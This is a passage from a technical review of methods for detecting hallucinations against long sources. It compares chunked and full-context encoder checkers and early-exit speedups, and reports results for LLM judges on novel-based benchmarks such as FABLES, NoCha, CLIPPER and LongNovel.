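| F1 | 0.499 | 0.101 |
| Precision, calculated from recall and F1 | 0.46 | about 0.5 |

Liu, He and colleagues conclude that long documents need full-context checking and that chunk-based checking often fails on them. Their test supports only part of this, because it doesn't include a chunked baseline, even though LettuceDetect could have covered any of these sources in three or four windows. The result does show that a builder shouldn't simply truncate. But the full reader is also unreliable, since it missed almost half of the unsupported text, and more than half of what it flagged was supported.

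Liu, He and colleagues' explanation for LettuceDetect's low recall, that it misses errors because the evidence lies outside its window, is also doubtful. An invented detail is no better supported by half a document than by the whole, so a working checker should still flag it, along with many true statements whose evidence has been cut. Truncation should therefore produce high recall and many false alarms. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a large language model judging code, which took a function's absence from a truncated file as evidence that the function was invented.

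LettuceDetect did the opposite. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged only about a ninth as much text as was wrong. Truncation may explain part of this, if the model detects errors mainly by finding the passage they contradict and misses those whose passage was cut. But it still had nearly half of the average source, so truncation should have reduced recall by about half, not nine-tenths.

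It may instead have given a default answer. When Khan and T removed all the evidence from their documents, the released model gave the same answer to 91% of the sentiment questions, and the version trained on short texts gave the same answer to all of them. For a checker that labels tokens, the natural default is "supported", because most tokens in its training data are. If so, part of LettuceDetect's failure comes from inputs longer than it was trained on and would have occurred even if its window had included all the evidence. Running the 32,000-token checker on the truncated sources would separate the effect of the window from the differences between the two models, but the published results don't include this test.

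The full reader's recall is surprisingly high. It found 55% of the unsupported text, even though the answer comes after the source and only about the last 2,000 tokens of the source, 11% of the average length, lie within the distance at which the encoder could reliably restore a word. Detecting an error may be easier than recovering an exact word, or some of the injected errors may be visible in the answer alone. As with the BookSum test, a control without the source would help to distinguish these explanations.

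A system can't use its confidence to detect truncation. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether the evidence was visible or cut off. The version trained on long texts was more confident throughout, and a rule that accepted only answers above 0.9 let through 59% of the cases with missing evidence, and 65% of those answers were wrong. Laya's output shows when a text has been cut, but not whether the missing part mattered. Counting how often a source exceeds the limit is therefore a better safeguard than a confidence threshold.

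### The cost on short sources

On RAGTruth, the 32,000-token checker reached a token-level F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.616 for LettuceDetect-large. The gap was smaller for whole answers, at 77.0% against 79.2%. The eight-point gap in locating faulty words matters to a user who wants them highlighted, although Liu, He and colleagues describe the results as preserved performance.

Most of that drop probably comes from model size, since LettuceDetect-large uses a bigger encoder. The model card from llm-semantic-router also lists the base version of LettuceDetect, which scores 0.563 on tokens and 76.0% on whole answers. The model with the longer window scores two or three points lower than that version on tokens and no lower on whole answers. The training data differ too, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stretching the window.

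### Long windows and chunks on the same texts

Khan and T come closest to making the missing comparison. They had two versions of Laya read the same documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens in three ways. In one, the scan, the model reads overlapping 312-token windows and keeps its most confident answer, much like the max rule.

| Reading method | Released | Trained on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens only | 28% | 33% |
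| One 2,048-token window | 33% | 39% |
| Scan of short windows | 40% | 46% |

The scan beat the long window by seven or eight points, which Khan and T attribute to less distracting text in each window. They didn't run the scan on the version trained on long texts, where the long window might have won. Bouke's results with short sources suggest it would have, since an ordinary entailment model did better with chunks, while AlignScore and MiniCheck, trained on longer passages, did better with the full text.

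*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) found a large advantage for full reading in document search. It used ModernBERT to find passages in company reports longer than 8,192 tokens. The model scored 43.1 when it read each report whole and 25.4 when it read overlapping windows of 8,192 tokens. The advantage surprised the researchers because the model had never trained on texts as long as the reports. Finding a relevant passage is easier than judging a claim against it, so the result may not carry over to grounding.

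*eTracer* (2026) is closer to a grounding check. The system marks which passages support or contradict a statement, and its developers tested it reading the retrieved documents in separate groups of at most 2,048 or 1,024 tokens. This mostly hurt its detection of support, which more often depends on evidence spread across documents. For contradictions, F1 was still 87.6 with the smaller groups. In the example contract, chunking would likewise make the weekend claim harder to check than the subcontracting claim, provided that the aggregation rule counts contradictions.

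All of these windows are much shorter than the contract. A 32,000-token encoder would have to read it in at least four pieces, and the fault clause and the definition of Service Hours would still be in different pieces.

### Speed and early exit

Liu, He and colleagues measured the speed of their encoder on a data-centre GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory. The times below are in milliseconds per case, converted from their reported throughput where necessary.

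| Input length in tokens | All layers, one case at a time | All layers, batches of eight | Exit at layer 16, batches of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 8,000 | 17 | 10.9 | not given |
| 16,000 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 24,000 | 67 | 63 | 47 |

For a single request, 8,000 tokens take hardly longer than 512, because most of the time is fixed overhead. Beyond 8,000, attention makes processing time grow faster than input length. In batches, reading 24,000 tokens as three windows of 8,000 would take about 33 milliseconds, roughly half as long as reading them at once. All these times are short enough for an interactive service, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer either method.

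The last column uses early exit. The encoder has 22 layers, each refining the output of the one before. The team attached a small classifier to layers 6, 11 and 16 so the checker can stop at any of them. Each classifier has about 265,000 parameters and is trained partly on the correct labels and partly to match the full model's probabilities. The paper and the model card, *ModernBERT-32K Hallucination Detector with Early Exit Adapters*, give different accuracy figures.

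| Last layer used | Share of computation | F1 in the paper | F1 on the model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 11 | 50% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 16 | 73% | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 22 (full model) | 100% | 95.5% | 98.4% |

In both versions, stopping at layer 16 lowers the score by about three points. These scores come from a validation set on which the full model exceeds 95%, but it scores 77% on RAGTruth's test answers and 0.50 on the long sources. The validation cases must be much easier, and stopping early could lower scores more on harder cases. The results don't include accuracy by exit layer for long documents, where the team most recommends early exit.

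Liu, He and colleagues also report that the speedup grows with length. Exiting at layer 6 does show this, with the speedup rising from 3.4 times at 512 tokens to 3.9 times at 24,000, but that exit is too inaccurate to use. Exiting at layer 16 gives a speedup of between 1.3 and 1.4 times at every length, as expected from skipping 6 of 22 layers.

The model card also offers a version that stops once the model is confident enough. Its sample code averages confidence over every input token, including the source, so a few doubtful words in the answer would barely affect the average for a 20,000-token document. The code runs all 22 layers before it checks the earlier ones, so as written it saves no time.

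### Checkers released later in 2026

In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 32,000-token encoder, published a new generation of LettuceDetect with two models. One is an encoder with 307 million parameters that still reads 8,192 tokens. The other is a language model with two billion parameters that reads 32,768 tokens and writes out the unsupported passages. They trained both on documents, code and the output of software tools, with errors that a language model had injected.

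The larger model was better on every type of source. Its F1 for locating errors was 0.689 overall, against 0.642 for the encoder, and on code it was 0.602 against 0.508. The longer window may contribute, since Kovács and colleagues say that code, tool output and structured documents use it most. But the largest gap, 0.749 against 0.579, was on questions about research papers, where the source is only five retrieved excerpts. Model size and type are therefore at least as likely to explain the difference.

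Encoders without a fixed length limit are also in development. *Avey-B* (2026) describes one that was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens but could still find planted facts in texts of up to 96,000 tokens, almost the length of the example contract. Some test questions ask for the first or second of two entries with the same label, so the model must track order as well as content. These tests still only involve finding a planted entry, while a checker must also decide whether what it finds supports the claim.

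## Tests graded by length: long-context judges

A long-context judge receives the whole source, but only experiments can show how often it misreads that source. Researchers have mostly used novels. A recent novel is as long as a large contract, models are unlikely to have learned its plot in training, and people who have already read it can label claims about it at a reasonable cost.

### Prompting the judge

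The judge's prompt contains the source, the text to check, a rule for the verdict and a format for the reply. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) give the judge a whole book followed by one claim. The judge must first explain its decision in a paragraph, then answer "true" only if the entire claim is true according to the book.

*LongNovel* submits a whole summary instead and asks for a score from 0 to 5, where 3 or more is a pass. Omissions don't count against the summary. A 3 allows vague wording or simplified causes, while a 2 means a clear error, such as a wrong name or number.

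The order of the source and summary can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. On sources of 16,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.755 with the source first and 0.590 with the summary first. On sources of 100,000 tokens, it scored 0.670 and 0.480. Putting the summary first made no difference to GPT-5.2's score at the shorter length and lowered it by 0.03 at the longer one, while a few small models did better with the summary first. For the commercial judges, putting the source first is not only more accurate but also cheaper, because the system can cache the source.

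Asking for an explanation has less predictable effects. In a pilot with 176 pairs of claims, Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 50% of the pairs correctly when it explained first and 49% when it gave only a verdict. Claude 3 Opus scored 40% both ways. In the full test, 68% of Opus's explanations contained "true" or "false" in the first sentence, so it often gave its verdict at the start. In *LongNovel*, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.670 to 0.750 at 100,000 tokens and lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610.

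### FABLES: summaries labelled by readers

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels, which average 121,000 tokens. Five language models summarised each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Labelling the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

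The researchers then tested automatic judges on 723 claims about seven of the books. They left out the partly supported and unverifiable claims, which made the test easier than real use. Of the remaining claims, 69 were unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores for each kind of claim. The last two columns are approximations calculated from those scores.

| Judge and evidence | F1, supported claims | F1, unsupported claims | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms |
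|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.305 | 0.167 | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 | 40% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 | 59% | 5% |

The high scores on supported claims mean little, because a judge that passed every claim would score 0.950. Reading the whole book helped GPT-4 Turbo mainly by cutting its false-alarm rate from 33% to 7%, but it caught fewer unsupported claims than it had with five retrieved passages. Claude 3 Opus caught as many unsupported claims as GPT-4 Turbo had with retrieval, and raised far fewer false alarms.

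Even that judge would be hard to use on a whole summary. The summaries contain about 24 claims each, so if false alarms are independent, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate per claim would flag about 70% of error-free summaries.

The readers' quotations led to more false alarms than the search results did. Kim and colleagues explain that the quotations are often short and depend heavily on their context. A passage that convinces someone who knows the book may not be enough for a judge that sees only that passage. Some claims had no suitable quotation. One reader said she "could recite the entire book" as evidence for a general claim about the plot. About half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers classified could be refuted only by inference, not by a direct statement in the text.

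### NoCha: pairs of true and false claims

A judge can look accurate by giving the more common answer most of the time. Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha benchmark prevents this by pairing each true claim with a false one about the same event. The judge evaluates each claim separately and gets credit only if it is right about both, so random guessing would score about 25%. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs about 67 books of 49,000 to 336,000 tokens. When other readers checked a sample of 152 claims, they agreed with 148 of the labels.

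Six commercial models read whole books. The table also includes GPT-4o with passages from a keyword search, averaging 285 words each.

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly | False alarms | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 17.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 40.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 44.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
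| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 48.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o, 5 passages | 28.2% | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, 25 passages | 44.1% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 passages | 49.7% | 34.3% | 20.4% |

The models didn't all judge the same pairs because their window sizes and refusals differed. On a common set of about 350 pairs, GPT-4o scored 58.2% when given the whole book and 51.0% when given 50 passages, which make up 17% of an average book.

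The retrieval results match the pattern expected from the arithmetic. With only five passages, the judge often lacks the evidence and rejects two-thirds of the true claims. With 50, it rejects half as many true claims but accepts twice as many false ones.

For every judge in the table, pair accuracy is lower than the product of its accuracies on true and false claims. For example, GPT-4o's accuracies of 77.5% and 75.9% multiply to 58.8%, but it judged only 55.8% of the pairs correctly. A pair accuracy above the product would be expected if judges tended to get both claims about an event right when they understood it and both wrong when they missed it. When these judges were unsure, they apparently tended to give both claims the same answer.

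The explanations were also unreliable. Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read. Among the explanations for correct verdicts, they found mistakes in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the judge found the right evidence.

NoCha scores have risen since. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led in early 2025 with 67.4%. If its errors on the two claims were independent and equally common, it judged about 82% of single claims correctly, still well below the readers' 97%.

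### Evidence in one place or across the book

For 121 of the NoCha pairs, readers noted how much of the book someone would need in order to judge them.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six judges, whole book | GPT-4o, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 passages | GPT-4o, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12% | 59.8% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 40% | 47.6% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
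| Several parts of the book | 48% | 41.6% | 47.7% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Retrieval did at least as well as full reading when a sentence or two was enough, though this is based on only 15 pairs. Full reading had its clearest advantage on longer passages, which a keyword search tends to break up.

Averaged over the six judges, pairs that need evidence from several parts of the book were harder than pairs that need a sentence or two, a statistically significant difference, but were not significantly harder than pairs that need one longer passage. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from interpreting a stretch of narrative, and less from the distance between pieces of evidence.

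Judges also did worse on books set in invented worlds. Pair accuracy averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a realistic setting lets models rely more on what they learned in training. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the historical books were longer than the contemporary ones. A contract poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it defines its own terms. A judge that relies on the usual meaning of "Service Hours" instead of the contract's definition will get the weekend claim wrong.

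### The same claims in a longer text

Book length had little relation to accuracy among the six commercial judges. The correlation was −0.02 for GPT-4o and −0.09 for Claude 3 Opus, and the effect of length was also not significant in a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each pair. But each book has different claims, so this comparison could miss a real effect if the claims about longer books were easier.

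Karpinska and colleagues avoided this problem with four collections of stories and essays. They asked about one story at a time and gave the judge either that story, averaging 8,500 tokens, or the entire collection of 81,000 to 129,000 tokens, keeping the claims and their evidence the same. The table gives the share of pairs each model judged correctly, counting only the pairs it judged at both lengths.

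| Judge | Pairs | Story alone | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 64% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 51% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 55% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 56% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 41% | 41% |

The drop for Claude 3 Opus is too large to be due to chance. Each of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but none of the six judges improved with the longer text. These results are better evidence that longer text makes judges worse than any comparison between books. They also show that the harm varies, since the two Gemini models lost almost nothing.

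Nearly all of the loss came from accepting false claims. On the 25 pairs that all six models judged both ways, they accepted 74% of the true claims with the story alone and 75% with the collection, but their average false acceptance rate rose from 15% to 31%. Chunked checkers show the same pattern under the max rule, but the aggregation rule can't be the cause here. One possible explanation is that a longer text contains more material that loosely fits a false detail.

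The added stories were unrelated to the claims. In a contract, the added text is about the same parties and obligations, and Liu and Zhao found that related passages mislead models much more than irrelevant ones, so the loss could be larger.

### Where the evidence lies

The same experiment gives some evidence about how a story's position in the collection relates to judges' accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues divided each collection into thirds and reported accuracy by the third in which the story begins. The table combines the results of all six judges.

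| Position of the story | Judgements | Story alone | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 164 | 62% | 44% |
| Middle third | 87 | 59% | 39% |
| Last third | 76 | 43% | 49% |

The judges lost 18 to 20 points on stories from the first two-thirds of a collection and nothing on stories from the last third. The claims about the last stories were harder to begin with, so raw accuracy in the collection would hide this difference. The six judges share the same pairs, and at most 16 of those concern the last third. Karpinska and colleagues don't draw a conclusion from such a small sample.

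Kim and colleagues found a similar tendency in book summaries. At least a fifth of those by Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the end of the book. In both cases, the end of the source is closest to where the model begins to write. If judges of contracts behave the same way, they should notice the amendment at token 97,000 more reliably than the definition at token 2,000.

### CLIPPER: training on synthetic claims

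People charged about $1.70 for each NoCha claim, which is too expensive for training data. Asking a language model to write claims from a whole book is cheaper but works badly. When Pham and colleagues checked 52 claims Claude wrote this way, only 27% were free of errors. Many explanations cited the wrong chapters, and some "false" claims were true.

Their method, CLIPPER, first shortens the book. Claude writes an outline of each chapter, and GPT-4o writes a summary of the whole book. Claude then uses the outlines and summary to write pairs of true and false claims, each with reasoning that refers to particular chapters. Of 66 claims checked by hand, 83% were free of errors. The claims cost five cents each. Each training example combines a claim and its reasoning with the full text of the book, so the model still has to learn to find the evidence there.

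The researchers trained three small models on 16,000 claims about public-domain books averaging 90,000 tokens. The table gives the share of pairs judged correctly.

| Model | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 51.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 73.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76.0% | 32.2% |
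| ProLong-8B, trained on short stories | 63.0% | 24.1% |
| ProLong-8B, trained on whole books | 75.0% | 32.3% |

The trained models improve greatly on CLIPPER's own test but still score only seven points above guessing on NoCha. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because CLIPPER's claims cover events important enough to appear in an outline, while the readers who wrote NoCha's claims also included small details. Claims about a contract often concern small details too.

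Training on whole books worked better than training on claims about stories averaging about 740 tokens, which agrees with the results for encoders trained on short and long texts. But training on claims about one chapter worked slightly better than training on claims that connect several chapters, even for judging claims that connect chapters. The trained Qwen model was still too lenient. On claims that connect chapters, it accepted 97 false ones and rejected only 37 true ones.

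### LongNovel: four lengths from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel*, from August 2026, tests newer judges at four set lengths. Its sources are 29 Chinese novels and the English chapters in BookSum, all with human-written summaries. The researchers joined consecutive chapters until the text reached about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, then had Gemini 3 Pro condense the matching summaries into one.

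Some of the faulty summaries contain errors that language models made when summarising the novels. Two other models scored these summaries, and a third settled the label. The remaining faulty summaries were written by humans, then rewritten by a model to add one or more of eight types of error, such as a wrong number, a reversed order of events or an invented cause. Two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, with an agreement of 0.90 on whether a summary contained an error. Half of the test summaries at each length are faulty.

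The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
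| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

*LongNovel* counts an unusable reply as an error, so a score far below 0.5 doesn't mean that a judge confuses good summaries with bad ones. At the two longest lengths, Llama-3.1-8B never gave a usable score, because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary of the novel.

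The same rule probably explains MiniCheck's decline. At 100,000 tokens it caught none of the 50 faulty summaries and passed 31 of the 50 good ones. If it had flagged the other 19 as faulty, it should have flagged some of the faulty summaries too, so most of the 19 were probably unusable replies. Even at 16,000 tokens it passed nearly everything. The test apparently gave it whole summaries and undivided sources, although its developer advises splitting any document of more than 32,000 tokens. The test shows that MiniCheck doesn't work as a long-context judge, but it didn't measure how well MiniCheck would check single claims against chunks of a novel.

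Errors in numbers and events were the easiest to find, and errors in causes and in the order of events were the hardest. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in order. A judge can still miss a wrong number if that number appears in the source with a different event. In one source, an emperor sends 70,000 troops to a war and leads 40,000 against a rebellion. DeepSeek-v4 gave a perfect score to a summary in which he put down the rebellion with 70,000. A judge could similarly miss a summary that swaps the payment periods in a contract giving customers 45 days to pay and the supplier 30.

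### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 0.480 to 0.760 at 100,000 tokens, about level with GPT-5.2, even though the training sources were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model passed more of the good summaries than GPT-5.2 did (98% versus 70%) but caught fewer of the faulty ones (54% versus 78%). A company that has people review every flagged answer might prefer GPT-5.2, while one that blocks flagged answers automatically might prefer the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.

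Some of the gain may come from the model recognising how the errors were made, because the same procedure produced the training and test summaries. At 16,000 tokens, training only on errors that models made naturally raised Qwen3-8B from 0.568 to 0.577, and adding deliberate errors raised it to 0.773. Deliberate errors account for 48 of the 100 faulty test summaries at that length. The results don't include a control that reads the summary without the source. At 100,000 tokens, training on natural errors alone raised the score to 0.710, so recognising deliberate errors can't explain most of the gain there.

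### Retrieval compared with full reading

*LongNovel* also tests a retrieval method on the two longest sets. The method splits the summary into pieces of about 75 characters without breaking sentences, and finds the part of the novel that best matches each piece. The judge reads a wide window around that part. If a piece fails, the judge checks it again against the whole source. The summary passes only if every piece passes.

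| Judge and method | Balanced accuracy | Good summaries passed | Faulty summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, full reading, 64,000 tokens | 0.680 | 98% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3, retrieval, 64,000 tokens | 0.510 | 16% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2, full reading, 64,000 tokens | 0.810 | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval, 64,000 tokens | 0.830 | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-v3, full reading, 100,000 tokens | 0.670 | 98% | 36% |
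| DeepSeek-v3, retrieval, 100,000 tokens | 0.500 | 8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, full reading, 100,000 tokens | 0.740 | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval, 100,000 tokens | 0.750 | 68% | 82% |

*LongNovel* attributes the difference to false alarms that accumulate over the pieces, as they do over the claims in a long answer. The figures fit this explanation. If errors are independent, pass rates of 16% and 80% at 64,000 tokens mean that DeepSeek-v3's false alarm rate per piece is about eight times GPT-5.2's, whatever the number of pieces. With 40 pieces, the rates would be 4.5% and 0.6%. DeepSeek-v3 also improved steadily as the pieces grew from 50 to 150 characters, which meant it had fewer decisions to make.

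DeepSeek-v3 had read the whole source before rejecting any piece, so missing evidence can't explain its false alarms. The comparison therefore mostly tests splitting the summary. It doesn't test the usual kind of retrieval, which supplies only a few passages, because the average input was still about 37,000 tokens at the 64,000-token length and 59,000 at the longest.

### Whether accuracy has to fall with length

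*LongNovel* reports a downward trend with length, but its best judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, doesn't follow it. Most of the changes in the table are too small to establish a trend. Each of the two longest lengths has only 100 summaries, so the 95% intervals are about ±0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.085 between the shortest and longest sources, with a standard error of roughly 0.056, so chance could explain the drop. Chance could also explain GPT-5.2's fall and DeepSeek-v4-flash's rise.

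The clearest declines are in the share of errors caught by the older DeepSeek models, which fell from 58% to 36% for DeepSeek-v3 and from 59% to 38% for DeepSeek-r1. Both passed nearly all the good summaries. They became more lenient, as the judges of the story collections did. GPT-5.2 became stricter, passing 80% of the good summaries at the shortest length and 70% at the longest, while catching about the same share of errors. A threshold chosen on short documents could therefore be too lenient or too strict on long ones.

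Differences between judges are better established than changes with length. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.830 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.670. A majority vote of these two and GPT-5.2 scored 0.820, no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

Even if the decline in *LongNovel* is real, the length of the source may not be the cause. The summaries grow from 900 words at the shortest length to 1,500 at the longest, so the judge has more statements to check. Each word of the longest summaries also covers nearly four times as much of the novel as a word of the shortest, which probably makes the statements more general. To isolate length, a test would have to use the same summary at every length, as the story collections did with their claims.

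The controlled results from 2024 and newer ones from *LongNovel* suggest that the effect of length depends on the model. Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points when the relevant story was part of a collection, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about two. Two years later, DeepSeek-v4-flash showed no sign of decline up to 100,000 tokens. Stronger models have appeared since, so a judge chosen today may do better than any in these tables.

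All of these tests use fiction, apart from one book of essays. A contract states its terms more directly than a novel reveals a character's motives, so single clauses should be easier to check. But an amendment can cancel a clause, while later chapters rarely cancel earlier ones. One of *LongNovel*'s prompts tells the judge to accept a description from early in the story even if later events overturn it. That is sensible for a plot summary, but under the same instruction a judge would accept the subcontracting claim, because it matches the original clause.
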